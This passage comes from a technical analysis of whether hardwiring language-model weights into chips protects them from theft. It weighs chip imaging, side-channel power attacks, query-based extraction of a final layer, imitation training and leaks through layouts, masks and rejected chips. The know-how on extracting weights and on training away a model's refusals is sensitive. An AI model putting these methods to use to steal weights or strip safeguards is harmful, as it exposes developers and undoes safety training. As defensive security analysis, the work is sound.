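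An attacker would not need the facility every day, because much of the work is analysing images on a computer. This helps explain how Lanieri could spend almost three months on a ROM for €30,000. But a 4-gigabyte model is about 38,000 times larger than that ROM by Lanieri's count, and an attacker would also have to pay specialists to develop a delayering process for a large chip. Several hundred thousand dollars seems a more reasonable guess than $50,000 for a first attempt on a single-chip model, though the actual cost could be much lower or higher.

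The $2,000 baseline is less useful because it is the cost of copying unencrypted weights from a GPU with ordinary software, which Li says takes under an hour and needs no special equipment. (A chart in the same paper puts the baseline at $1,000.) The comparison shows that opening a chip costs more than copying an unprotected file, but not whether it costs more than stealing weights that their owner encrypts in storage and decrypts only inside protected hardware.

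Even $1.8 million is not much compared with the value of a leading model. It is about 2% of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4. In RAND's classification, it exceeds the $1 million budget of a crime syndicate's operation but is well within the $10 million of a leading state-sponsored group. Li recognises this limit, presenting the cost barrier as a deterrent for models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train and recommending additional protection for frontier models.

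### Wrong bits and spare chips

A model, unlike a cryptographic key, still works with some bits wrong, and a simple calculation suggests how many errors would matter. Suppose a thief misreads a fraction q of the weights, and each misread weight takes a random value from the same distribution as the others. If the distribution has mean zero and variance σ², the average squared error per weight is

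$$q \cdot E[(w' - w)^2] = 2q\sigma^2$$

because the wrong value w′ and the right value w vary independently. Rounding weights with a bell-curve distribution to 16 evenly spaced levels already causes an average squared error of about 0.012σ², even with the best choice of spacing. The misreadings add the same amount of error when 2q = 0.012, so q = 0.6%. In an 8-billion-weight model, the thief could get nearly 50 million weights wrong before the reading errors did as much damage as the quantization.

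Experiments with noisy weights also suggest that a copy read with some errors could still work. Büchel and colleagues added simulated phase-change noise to every weight of Phi-3-mini, and the model still worked. A thief could also repair a badly read copy with further training, as Brown and colleagues did after much harsher compression.

Real reading errors would be less evenly spread than the calculation assumes. A speck of dust could hide thousands of neighbouring weights, and a misread scaling factor would distort every weight in its group. Some weights also matter far more than others. But the thief can detect serious damage by running the copy on ordinary text and checking how well it predicts the next word. If the thief also has a working chip, comparing its answers with the copy's is a more direct test.

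*From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* notes that reverse engineers may correct certain errors more efficiently by checking whether the recovered circuit makes sense than by studying the images again. In a Metal-Embedding chip, each input of a neuron should connect to exactly one region, because it has exactly one weight. If a traced wire connects to no region or to two, the thief knows where to look again. A ROM that encodes bits as present or missing links doesn't allow this check, because both readings are valid.

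Because every chip with the same hardwired model carries the same weights, a thief can ruin several while learning how to expose the right layers, then use others for the final images. If each reading gets 1% of the bits wrong and the errors are independent, taking the majority of three readings lowers the error rate to about 0.03%. Majority voting does not correct errors that recur in the same place on every chip, such as a via that is always hard to see. In analog chips programmed with the same weights, averaging over several chips would also reduce random programming errors.

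The thief recovers the version of the model on the chip. From an HC1, that would be the compressed 3-bit and 6-bit weights, not the developer's more precise originals. Any adapter would be missing because it is stored in SRAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off. A thief who photographed all 16 chips of the Hardwired-Neurons LPU would still have to steal the embedding table separately or train a replacement, because the design keeps that table in external memory.

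### Making the chip harder to read

Chip designers can camouflage cells so that their appearance does not reveal their function. Lanieri describes two ways to do this. One is to add dummy vias, which appear to connect two layers but do not. The other is to change a transistor's doping so that a logic gate performs a different function from the one its shape suggests. In a weight array, dummy vias could make every cell look the same from above.

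Camouflage works better in irregular logic than in an array of identical cells. An attacker who learned to distinguish a real via from a dummy in one weight cell could apply the same test to all the others. They might cut a cross-section to find the difference, then use charge imaging like that used on the RP2350, though this would be slower than photographing metal. A scanning electron microscope can also show doping differences in a suitably prepared sample. Lanieri suggests a coating that spoils electron images, but found no research on whether one would work.

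Scrambling the positions of the weights gives little protection if the scrambling is part of the wiring. Lanieri recovered the order of the ROM's bits by tracing its selection circuits, and the same approach would work on any fixed arrangement. Encryption with a secret key protects the weights better. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend encrypting stored data with a circuit scattered among the chip's ordinary logic, where an attacker would struggle to find it. They consider it better still to give each device its own key, so that breaking one does not expose the rest.

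Giving each chip its own key does not suit hardwired weights, because every chip has the same pattern and needs the same information to unscramble it. If the chips store that information in antifuses, a thief can try to read it from any one of them.

The owner could instead send the key to each chip at start-up, after verifying the chip's identity, and have the chip keep it only in SRAM. The key would control which physical wire receives each input, as in the crossbar design by Rahman and Burleson. Someone who photographed the metal would then know the weights but not which inputs they multiply. None of the three hardwired designs includes this. It would require a switching network in front of each layer, and tests of whether statistical patterns in the weights reveal the order of the inputs. The owner would also have to protect and deliver a key, as with an encrypted file.

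Tamper sensors also offer limited protection. Some secure chips have a mesh of fine wires over the top layer and erase their secrets if a wire breaks. The chip needs power to do this, and an attacker normally images a chip with the power off. More importantly, a sensor cannot erase weights that are part of the metal. It could trigger erasure of the cells in an in-memory chip, but only if the chip was running or had a battery when the attacker opened the package.

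Sensors are more useful for protecting a key. Zonenberg and colleagues note that especially secure devices keep secrets in battery-backed SRAM, which they can wipe when they detect tampering. Lanieri dismisses battery-powered defences against imaging because an attacker can find the battery and remove it. But if the battery preserves the unscrambling key, removing it destroys the key and leaves the attacker with scrambled weights.

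## What a working chip leaks about its weights

Someone who has a chip can run it and take measurements without destroying it. Transistors draw power when they switch, and how many switch depends on the numbers they are processing, including the weights. The chip's output also depends on the weights, and the chip must produce output to be useful. The third premise holds only if neither the chip's physical behaviour nor its output reveals the weights.

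### Guessing one weight

Correlation power analysis, first used against cipher chips, recovers a secret number by testing guesses. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works on neural networks. The attacker runs the chip on known inputs and records its power use each time; each recording is called a trace. For every possible weight, the attacker works out what the chip would have calculated and predicts the power needed, for instance by counting the 1s in the binary result. The weight whose predictions best match the traces is probably the right one.

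Suppose the real weight is 3 and the attacker tries three guesses. The power figures below are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Input | Measured power | 1s in the product if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Correlation with measured power** | | **1.00** | **−0.24** | **0.27** |

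A guess of 6 would fit as well as 3, because 6x is 3x shifted one place to the left and has the same number of 1s. To tell them apart, the attacker can wait until the chip adds a second product to the first, then predict how many bits change when the new total overwrites the old one. Brosch and colleagues guessed two 8-bit weights at once this way, testing 65,536 pairs. With a single multiplier on an FPGA, they needed about 20,000 traces.

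Fixed weights help the attacker because their effect repeats in every trace, while random noise averages out. The same is true of any server that runs one model for months, but the owner of a hardwired chip cannot change the weights even after discovering that someone has been measuring the chip. Li acknowledges that the Immutable Tensor Architecture would have this weakness.

Attackers need far fewer traces if they can practise on a similar device first. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recorded 50,000 traces from a microcontroller while it ran networks with known random weights. After that, 171 traces were enough to recover a single 32-bit weight exactly in 99% of attempts. They practised on the same board they later attacked, which probably made the task easier.

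An attacker can't load known weights into a hardwired chip to practise on. But Taalas's chips differ only in two metal layers, and the HC1 runs a public model, so an attacker could practise on an HC1 before measuring a chip from the same platform with a secret model. They would first have to work out how Taalas had compressed the public weights.

### Tens of thousands of weights at once

A chip that does many multiplications in parallel is much harder to attack. When Brosch and colleagues ran eight or more multipliers in parallel, wrong guesses matched the measurements better than right ones, even with 100,000 traces. In a simulation without noise, the attack's limit was about 15 multipliers. More traces may not solve the problem, because all the multipliers receive the same input, so their power use rises and falls together instead of averaging out like random noise.

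The HC1 is far beyond this limit. It generates 17,000 tokens a second and has to apply 8 billion weights for each one. Even with a clock running at 2 billion ticks a second, it would have to apply 68,000 weights per tick.

An attacker can reduce the interference by holding a small electromagnetic probe over one part of the chip. In the FPGA experiment, the probe would have had to isolate four or fewer multipliers. The HC1 has about one weight per 0.1 square micrometres, so a square patch 0.1 millimetres wide holds about 100,000 weights, though they would not all be active at once.

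An attacker can also choose inputs that are zero everywhere except in one place, which leaves most multipliers idle. Potluri and Koushanfar describe this as making parallel hardware behave more like serial hardware. Ordinary users of a language model cannot supply such inputs, because the embedding table turns each token into mostly nonzero numbers, but whoever controls the host computer in Li's design can.

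### What attackers have recovered

About four-fifths of the work that Potluri and Koushanfar classified by target concerned a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), and only a fifth concerned its weights. They found no work on attacking or protecting transformers through hardware.

A well-known attack on Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial AI chip, recovered only the model's architecture. *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, a press release from North Carolina State University, describes how researchers placed a probe on the chip. They compared the probe's signal with 5,000 recordings of possible first layers, picked the closest, and used it to choose 5,000 candidates for the next layer. The reported accuracy of 99.91% refers to the layer settings, so a thief would still have to train new weights.

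Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras. Collecting traces took ten days on one board (about 15 million traces, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, 2026) and one day on a newer one. The analysis then took five or six minutes per weight. At five minutes each, 8 billion weights would take one machine 76,000 years. An attacker could divide the work, but would need tens of thousands of machines to finish within a year.

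A later attack needed far fewer. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) modelled the combined power use of a group of parallel calculations that share a weight, instead of treating all but one as noise. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, one at a time, by setting the other inputs to zero. They also attacked a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, running on an ordinary graphics card, using an antenna a metre away behind glass. Assuming they already knew seven neighbouring weights, they tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 candidates in each of three grids. The correct value ranked first in one grid, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

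*BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* attacked physical devices. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) instead used simulated power measurements to test whether such methods could copy an entire trained network. A copy had to classify images as accurately as the original, but its weights did not all have to match. The table compares these results with the microcontroller attack and an older one from *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021).

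| Attack | Hardware | Traces | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillo and colleagues | Microcontroller | 50,000 for practice, then 171 | One weight of a tiny network |
| *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* | Small array of multipliers | 100,000 | Nine weights |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | All 288 weights in one layer |
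| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | RTX 4090 graphics card, from a metre away | 2 million | One weight, given seven others |
| Qaiss and colleagues | Simulation without noise | 5,000 | Working copy of a network with 550,000 weights |
| Qaiss and colleagues | Simulation without noise | 20,000 | Working copy of a network with 9.7 million weights |

The 9.7-million-weight network is the largest here that anyone copied in full, and that was only in a simulation without noise. An 8-billion-weight model is more than 800 times larger. Brosch and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted whole networks from microcontrollers, which multiply one pair of numbers at a time. But Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack on a physical device that recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth.

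Their simulated attack failed on a network with 11 million weights and 21 layers, even with 200,000 traces and more than $5,000 of computing. The network's depth mattered more than its size. In the 9.7-million-weight network, recovering the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. With noise tuned to match *BarraCUDA*, more than 12 million traces were enough to recover only 34% of the weights in another network's first layer and 2% of those in its second.

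These figures may overstate the difficulty of attacking a hardwired chip. The attack was hard partly because the networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, whose rounding often makes neighbouring guesses produce identical results. The attacker also had to choose among roughly 35,000 values for each weight, whereas a 4-bit weight has only 16. Qaiss and colleagues think that integer arithmetic may be easier to attack, but they did not test it. Fewer possible values would still not remove the interference from tens of thousands of other weights.

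Adapters are a more realistic target because they are small, and Horvath and colleagues point out that they may be all an attacker needs. Recovering an adapter of 131,072 weights at *BarraCUDA*'s rate would take one machine about 15 months, or ten machines about six weeks. These estimates assume that the attack works on the adapter's circuits, which nobody has shown for a chip like the HC1.

Electromagnetic signals can also expose the text a model is processing. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that extracts prompts and output tokens. This threatens users' privacy more than the secrecy of the weights, since a thief who has their own chip already knows the prompts they entered.

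### The power use of a crossbar

The power that an analog crossbar uses depends directly on its weights. A cell with conductance G and voltage V uses V²G, so the whole array uses

$$P = \sum_i V_i^2 \sum_j G_{ij}$$

In the earlier example, the first row's cells have conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens. Applying 0.1 volts to that row alone would use 0.3 microwatts, from which an attacker could calculate that the two conductances add up to 30 microsiemens, but not the conductance of each cell. A row with 4,096 cells would likewise reveal only the sum of their conductances.

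Storing each weight as the difference between two cells hides even more, because weights of 3 and −3 then use the same power. To separate the weights, an attacker would need a signal from individual columns, perhaps picked up by a probe held over the converter at the end of each one.

There is little experimental evidence on whether a working chip leaks its weights. *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2022) reports that simulated power traces revealed the type, order and size of a network's layers, but not its weights. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) cites a study in which traces from resistive memory could reveal a network model "under specific conditions". Neither paper shows that an attacker could recover a language model this way.

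### Calculating weights from answers

Some attacks use only a network's inputs and outputs. They work on networks whose units output zero until their total becomes positive. The attacker changes the input gradually and looks for points where the output's rate of change jumps because a unit has switched on. By comparing the size of the jump for each input, the attacker can work out the relative sizes of that unit's weights.

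The cryptographer Adi Shamir and others used this approach on an image classifier with 1.2 million parameters, according to their paper's abstract, which Schneier (2024) quotes in *Model Extraction from Neural Networks*. The attack took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, whereas an earlier method would have needed to search 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities. Schneier calls the result more theoretical than practical. According to Qaiss and colleagues, such attacks depend on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64 bits, and on small, simple networks. A language model on a hardwired chip would be a poor target because it accepts only tokens and calculates with far fewer bits.

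Someone holding the chip could combine the two kinds of attack. Qaiss and colleagues describe recent work that uses electromagnetic measurements to tell whether a unit is on or off, so the attacker doesn't have to infer this from the final output.

A defence presented in 2025 trains the units in a layer to resemble one another, because the attacks rely on differences between them. NC State's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* reports that this changed accuracy by less than 1%. Attacks that took between 14 minutes and four hours on unprotected networks had not succeeded after days on protected ones. The defence adds no circuitry and does not slow the model, but the owner of a hardwired model would have to apply it before making the chip.

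Language models have a weakness in their final layer. This layer multiplies an internal list h, of perhaps 4,096 numbers, by a grid W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. If an attacker collects the scores from many queries as the columns of a grid S, then

$$S = WH$$

where the columns of H are the unknown internal lists. With 32,000 scores per query, S has 32,000 rows, but no more than 4,096 of its columns can be independent. The attacker can therefore find the model's width by counting the independent columns. Factoring S then gives W multiplied by some unknown square grid, so the attacker learns the final layer except for how its columns are mixed.

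Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the final layers of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted the score information their services returned. The attack did not recover the earlier layers.

Li's design would bring this weakness back, because the chip sends all 32,000 scores to the host computer, whereas a sealed chip would return only the chosen token. From about 4,096 independent outputs, the host could recover a mixed version of the final layer, which has 131 million weights.

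Even then, someone with unlimited access could estimate some of the scores. At 17,000 tokens a second, an attacker could ask for the next word after the same short prompt a million times in about a minute. If a word had a 10% chance of appearing, its observed frequency would typically be within 0.03 percentage points of that. But most of the vocabulary would never appear, so the attacker could not fill in the whole grid of scores.

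### Training an imitation

A thief can also train a new model to reproduce the original's answers. No sealed chip can prevent this entirely, because the new model learns from the same answers that paying customers receive.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit how fast each customer uses it, log their questions and close suspicious accounts. Someone who owns the chip faces none of these controls unless the manufacturer has built them in. At the HC1's speed, one chip would produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day while using less than 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Two weeks of output would be about 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of the data used to train even a small model such as Phi-3-mini, so it would probably not be enough to train a comparable model from scratch. A thief would do better to start from a public model and use the chip's answers to improve it.

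The imitation would have different weights from the original, and might have a different architecture. It would learn mainly about the subjects the thief asked about. Potluri and Koushanfar warn that it may acquire a biased version of the original's knowledge, because the thief usually lacks the original's training data. If the original refuses to answer certain questions, the thief gets only refusals to train the imitation on. A thief with the real weights could try to train the refusals away and recover the knowledge behind them.

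Stealing part of a model makes the whole easier to imitate. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers their simulated attack recovered and retrained the rest. The more layers they had recovered, the less training data they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original model's accuracy. They tested this only on image classifiers, but a thief who recovered a few layers of a language model might also save some of the cost of training.

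### What protection costs

Masking hides the link between power use and weights by splitting each input into random parts. To multiply 5 by a weight of 3, the chip might choose the random number 12 and split 5 into 12 and −7. It then multiplies each part by 3 separately and adds the results, 36 and −21, to get 15. Because the split changes every time, the attacker cannot predict the power used by either part.

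Masking is possible in principle with hardwired weights because the weights do not have to change. However, the chip has to do each multiplication twice, either by reusing the same circuit or by adding a second copy. Steps other than simple multiplication and addition need more elaborate methods.

Li estimates that masking and added noise would increase chip area and power use by 10 to 20%, but gives no experimental evidence. Potluri and Koushanfar list a masked design that needed 1.64 times the area and 5.5 times the power. At those ratios, the HC1 would grow from 815 to about 1,340 square millimetres, and its power use would rise from 200 to about 1,100 watts. Even a 10% increase in area would make the HC1 larger than a factory can print in one piece, so the designer would have to fit fewer weights on each chip.

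Shuffling the order of calculations adds less overhead. Brosch and colleagues say that it makes the number of traces an attacker needs grow quadratically, but it works only if the chip does not perform all of a layer's calculations at once. Hardwired chips get their speed from doing as much as possible in parallel, which leaves little to shuffle. Brosch and colleagues consider masking unnecessary against measurements of overall power once more than 15 multipliers share an input, and suggest extra protection mainly against local probes. Horvath and colleagues recommend metal shielding against distant antennas, but someone who owns the chip can remove the shielding.

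None of these measures stops imitation. The owner could build a speed limit into the chip. At 100 tokens a second, one chip would take more than six years to produce 20 billion tokens. But legitimate users would lose the speed that made the chip attractive, and a thief could get around the limit by buying more chips.

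## Copies of the weights outside the chip

Whoever designs a hardwired chip needs to know its weights, so the developer has to give them the whole model. The designer then has to send the foundry, which manufactures the chip, a drawing from which an expert can work out the weights. These copies may be easier to steal than the weights in the chip's metal.

RAND points out that most uses of a model's weights do not require free access to read all of them, so developers can keep the weights behind interfaces that hinder copying. Designing a hardwired chip is an exception because the chip's wiring depends on every weight.

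### From checkpoint to chip

Suppose a developer wants to hardwire an 8-billion-weight model. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights. One weight in the last checkpoint is −0.0309, stored in 16 bits. Quantization replaces it with the integer −3 and a scaling factor of 0.0104 that it shares with neighbouring weights. The compressed model takes up 4 gigabytes.

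The designer's software converts the −3 into a connection at a particular place on the chip. It saves the result in a layout file, which describes each layer as a set of shapes with coordinates. The foundry or a specialised mask maker turns the layout into photomasks, and the foundry uses them to print the chips. A test company then checks each chip against the designer's list of expected results.

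| Copy | Who has it | What a thief would have to do | With an ordinary accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Developer | Copy the file | Also exists |
| Compressed model | Developer and chip designer | Copy the file and learn its number format | Exists, but no chip designer has it |
| Working files, simulations and backups | Chip designer | Copy the files | No weights |
| Layout file | Chip designer and foundry | Copy the file and convert shapes into weights | No weights |
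| Mask data and photomasks | Foundry or mask maker | Copy the data or photograph the masks | No weights |
| Expected test results | Chip designer and test company | Solve for some of the weights | No weights |
| Surplus and rejected chips | Foundry, test and packaging companies | Run a surplus chip or photograph a rejected one | No weights |

### Two months at Taalas and TSMC

Taalas has said the most about how a model gets from a file to a chip. The Next Platform describes a workflow, developed with TSMC, that takes customers from model weights to working cards in two months. Bajic also gives two months, counted from when Taalas receives a model. Cherney reported for Reuters in February 2026 that TSMC needs about two months just to finish making a customised chip. If all three figures are right, Taalas's own part of the work must take little time.

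Automation probably explains the speed. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), an analyst firm's commentary, describes software that takes in trained weights and produces a design ready for manufacture. Automation helps security somewhat, because few engineers need to handle the weights by hand. But the people who run the computers that the software runs on could still copy the weights.

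AMD's purchase of Taalas may change who handles customers' weights outside the chip. Futurum reports that AMD is evaluating chip-design tools that Synopsys and Microsoft run in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Futurum suggests combining these tools with Taalas's software, in which case a customer's weights could also pass through Microsoft's machines.

Taalas does not appear to have published a policy on protecting customers' weights. Neither Bajic's announcement nor AMD's announcement of the purchase covers the subject. Taalas has not needed such a policy for its first product, because the model on the chip, Llama 3.1 8B, is openly available. Bajic says that this and the model's small size let the company put it on a chip "with minimal logistical effort". A developer with a secret model would presumably want contracts, isolated computers and a record of every copy.

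A developer could avoid handing its weights to another company's designers by designing the chip itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Google considered building the weights of its Gemini model into a chip called Frozen, then set the idea aside in favour of fixing only the model's architecture. But even a company that designs its own chips usually relies on an outside foundry, which would still receive the layout.

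### Reading weights from a layout or a mask

A layout file does not label the weights. *Reverse engineering an ASIC*, by van Driel and Post, describes how they solved a public puzzle by recovering a chip's circuit from its layout. The file contained shapes on numbered layers but did not identify which layers were metal. They identified the manufacturing process from the names of the logic cells, then used public documentation for that process to interpret the file.

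A foundry starts with much more information. Perez and Pagliarini (2020), in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing*, note that the foundry often supplies the documentation itself, and they call it trivial to convert a layout into a list of components and connections. Taalas drew much of its circuitry by hand, so a foundry engineer might not recognise its cells at first. But the engineer could learn to recognise them by comparing the HC1's layout with the published weights of Llama 3.1 8B, and then read the layout of a secret model on the same platform.

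This would be far easier than opening a chip, because the engineer would not have to remove layers, stitch together millions of images or correct reading errors. The layout file may be large. GDSII, a common format, uses 64 bytes to describe a rectangle, so drawing one rectangle for each of 8 billion weights would take 512 gigabytes. But an engineer who converted the shapes into weights before leaving would need to carry out only 4 gigabytes.

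Photomasks are also easier to read than chips. The printing machine normally shrinks the pattern on a mask by a factor of four, so a wire 40 nanometres wide on the chip is 160 nanometres wide on the mask. Each mask carries a single pattern on a flat plate, and mask makers already have equipment that scans whole plates for defects. For the Hardwired-Neurons LPU, Liu and colleagues use 10 masks that differ for each of the 16 chips, so parts of the model are on 160 masks. A thief would need most of these to assemble the whole model, but the same factory might store them all.

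### Surplus and rejected chips

A dishonest foundry may not need to extract the weights to steal the model. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes the risk that foundries can make more chips than the customer ordered and sell the rest illegally. Unlike an ordinary accelerator, a hardwired chip sold this way gives the buyer a working copy of the model, unless the chip also needs a key or an adapter that the foundry does not have.

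Chips that fail testing are a risk too. A fault in a power circuit or a few memory cells can make a chip unusable while leaving nearly all its weights intact in the metal. The Next Platform suggests that customers might order a few hundred thousand to a few million chips. If 20% of chips failed, an order for 300,000 working ones would leave 75,000 rejects. The factory would have to count and destroy them all, because a thief would need only a few to photograph the weights.

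Testing and packaging often take place at other companies, sometimes in other countries. Perez and Pagliarini think that, in practice, there is close to no chance that every company involved in making a modern chip is trustworthy.

### Why blank chips avoid the problem

The manufacturer of an ordinary accelerator never needs to see the models that will run on it. For example, SemiAnalysis tested OpenAI's recent inference chip, developed with Broadcom, on several open models and describes it as a general chip for language models. This suggests that its manufacturers did not need any of OpenAI's secret weights. The developer can send an encrypted model to the finished chips and release the key after attestation. SecurityWeek reports that RAND wants confidential computing to be standard.

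The developer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer to some extent. A foundry could add a hidden circuit, called a hardware Trojan, that leaks the weights later. According to *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019), in 2005 the US government identified untrusted foundries as the most significant weakness in the microelectronics supply chain. But the foundry would have to plan a Trojan before making the chip, hide it from inspection and find a way to collect the data. Stealing a hardwired model would take less work, because a foundry employee could copy a file that the customer had sent in the normal course of business.

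In-memory chips that keep their weights in flash, phase-change or resistive cells share this advantage, because the developer can program them in its own building. The developer must then protect the programming equipment. If each chip needs a model trained to fit its own random cells, the developer must also protect many versions of the weights file instead of one.

### Dividing the chip between two foundries

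Split manufacturing is a way to keep any one foundry from seeing a complete design. The first foundry makes the transistors and the lower metal layers, which require the most advanced equipment. A second foundry, which may use older equipment, adds the upper layers. Usually the designer trusts the second foundry but not the first.

The idea reached DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in about 2006, and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, later funded much of the research. Perez and Pagliarini describe 130-nanometre test chips that GlobalFoundries began making in Singapore and IBM finished in Burlington. In such demonstrations, the method caused almost no manufacturing faults and reduced performance by about 5%.

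The two foundries' processes have to fit together. A via made by the second foundry must land on a wire made by the first, with a margin on each side in case the layers do not line up exactly. In the simplest version of the rule, the wire's width has to satisfy

$$w_{\text{wire}} \ge w_{\text{via}} + 2e$$

where e is the margin. A via 40 nanometres wide with a 5-nanometre margin needs a wire at least 50 nanometres wide. Modern processes have more complicated rules, and Perez and Pagliarini add that the same foundry must make a metal layer and the vias directly beneath it, because the factory fills both with metal in one step.

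*Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2018) notes that the method assumes each foundry has access to only its own part of the design and the two foundries do not cooperate. Even if both assumptions hold, the first foundry may be able to guess the missing wires. Design software usually puts connected components close together to save space and time, so an attacker can join each loose end to the nearest plausible match.

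| Circuit attacked | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 gates | Nearest partner | 100% of missing connections correct |
| 3,513 gates | Nearest partner | 94% correct |
| 94,249 gates | Distance, timing, wire direction and other clues | 17% correct |
| 847,000 gates, split low in the wiring | Best of four location-based methods | 5.5% correct |
| 94,249 gates | Logic solver | A circuit with the same behaviour |

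Perez and Pagliarini compiled these results, which do not establish how secure the method is. Guessing from location worked much less well on large circuits, but the logic solver recovered a fully equivalent version of a fairly large circuit without using location.

Designers can also plant misleading clues. Patnaik and colleagues randomly swapped connections before laying out the chip, then restored the correct ones in the upper layers. In one large circuit, this raised the average distance between truly connected gates from 14 to 198 micrometres. On a set of small circuits, an attack that had found 94% of the missing connections in the original layouts found none in the altered ones. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) proposes locking the lower part of the circuit with a secret key that the second foundry builds into the upper wiring, and gives a formal proof of security.

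### Would it work for a hardwired model?

Nobody appears to have proposed split manufacturing for hardwired weights, so this paragraph is an inference from the published designs. Metal-Embedding looks unusually suitable, because a foundry that made only the layers below the eighth would learn nothing about the model's weights. The usual attacks would fail because the foundry couldn't tell from the distance between two components whether the weights will connect them.

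Regular circuits are normally a weak point. Perez and Pagliarini describe how an attacker can recognise a memory block from its lower layers and guess its missing wires, because memory blocks follow standard patterns. An attacker could recognise an array of hardwired neurons in the same way, but could not tell from the standard pattern whether a particular input belongs in the region for 3 or −2.

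The second foundry would see every weight. Withholding the drawing of the lower layers and the value each region stands for would be a poor defence, because there are only 16 regions and some values are much more common than others. The developer would therefore have to trust this foundry completely. However, the foundry could be smaller and closely supervised, because the weight layers do not need the most advanced equipment.

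It is less clear whether production of the HC1 could be split between two foundries this way. According to Cherney, Taalas customises the two weight layers after assembling a nearly complete chip, which seems to suit a split. But if those layers are among the finest, near the transistors, the second foundry would need equipment almost as advanced as the first.

It is also hard to find two foundries with compatible processes that are willing to share a customer's wafers. In 2020, Perez and Pagliarini wrote that split manufacturing was not part of the normal supply chain. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) and *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) consider dividing designs among stacked or neighbouring chips instead. With neighbouring chips, a separately made base called an interposer contains hidden wires between them. An interposer could not hold a separate connection for every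 weight. Even with one connection every 10 micrometres in each direction, a chip the size of the HC1 would have about 8 million connections, a thousandth of the number of weights.

A key that sets the order of each layer's inputs at start-up could protect the layout, the masks and the rejected chips as well as the finished chip. If the developer shuffled the inputs before giving the model to anyone, none of these would directly show the correct order. For weights of 3, −2, 1 and 4, for example, the designer and foundry might see 1, 3, 4 and −2.

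### Thefts from chip companies

Insiders have stolen valuable information from chip companies. In 2020, the Taiwanese foundry UMC pleaded guilty in a US court to trade secret theft and agreed to pay a $60 million fine. Engineers it had hired from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary had brought secrets about Micron's memory chips with them. In August 2025, prosecutors in Taiwan charged three former TSMC employees with stealing secrets about its 2-nanometre process. The prosecutors alleged that one of them had moved to Tokyo Electron, which supplies chipmaking equipment, and obtained the information from the other two, who still worked at TSMC.

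Both cases involved manufacturing know-how, and neither shows that a foundry has leaked a customer's design. A large foundry has a strong reason to prevent such leaks. TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with one another, including AMD and Nvidia, and would risk losing their business if it leaked their designs. But an employee working for a rival or a foreign government may not share this incentive. Such an employee would need only access to the right files and a way to take them out, not a microscope or any knowledge of how to attack a chip.

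### Guarding the original

The fourth premise therefore fails for hardwired chips as companies now make them. The developer still has to protect the same checkpoints, and several other companies also have copies. Each re-spin for a new model exposes that model's weights in the same way. Sharing the weights like this goes against RAND's advice to keep only a few central copies.

Split manufacturing cannot help if a thief gets the model from the developer or the chip designer. Perez and Pagliarini say that the method makes almost no sense when an attacker already has the complete list of components and connections. A thief with the model file has even less use for the chip itself, because the file may contain the original 16-bit weights, which are more accurate than the compressed ones in the chip's metal.

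Hardwiring can protect weights only at the serving stage, and developers have other ways to protect them there. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings designed to withstand attacks by the most capable states, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. RAND says developers could build them with proven technology, though the limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for many uses. Like hardwiring, such a building would not protect checkpoints kept elsewhere, but the developer could use it without sending the weights to a foundry.

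## What is lost when weights cannot be changed

Each new version of a hardwired model costs money and exposes another set of weights to theft. The fifth premise is that a model nobody can change is still worth deploying. That depends on what changes the developer will need to make.

A new model replaces every weight and often changes the number and size of the layers too. Further training changes each existing weight slightly. An adapter leaves the weights unchanged and adds a small correction. An urgent fix, such as one that stops a model from giving dangerous instructions, could take any of these forms but is needed within hours or days.

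| Change | GPU | Rewritable in-memory chip | Taalas HC1 | Hardwired-Neurons LPU and Immutable Tensor Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Load a file | Rewrite the cells, if the model fits | Make new chips | Make new chips |
| Further training | On the GPU itself | On GPUs, then rewrite the cells | On GPUs, then make new chips | On GPUs, then make new chips |
| Adapter | Yes | Yes, in digital memory | Yes, in SRAM | Not in the basic designs |
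| Urgent fix | Load corrected weights | Rewrite the cells | Adapter or outside filter | Outside filter |

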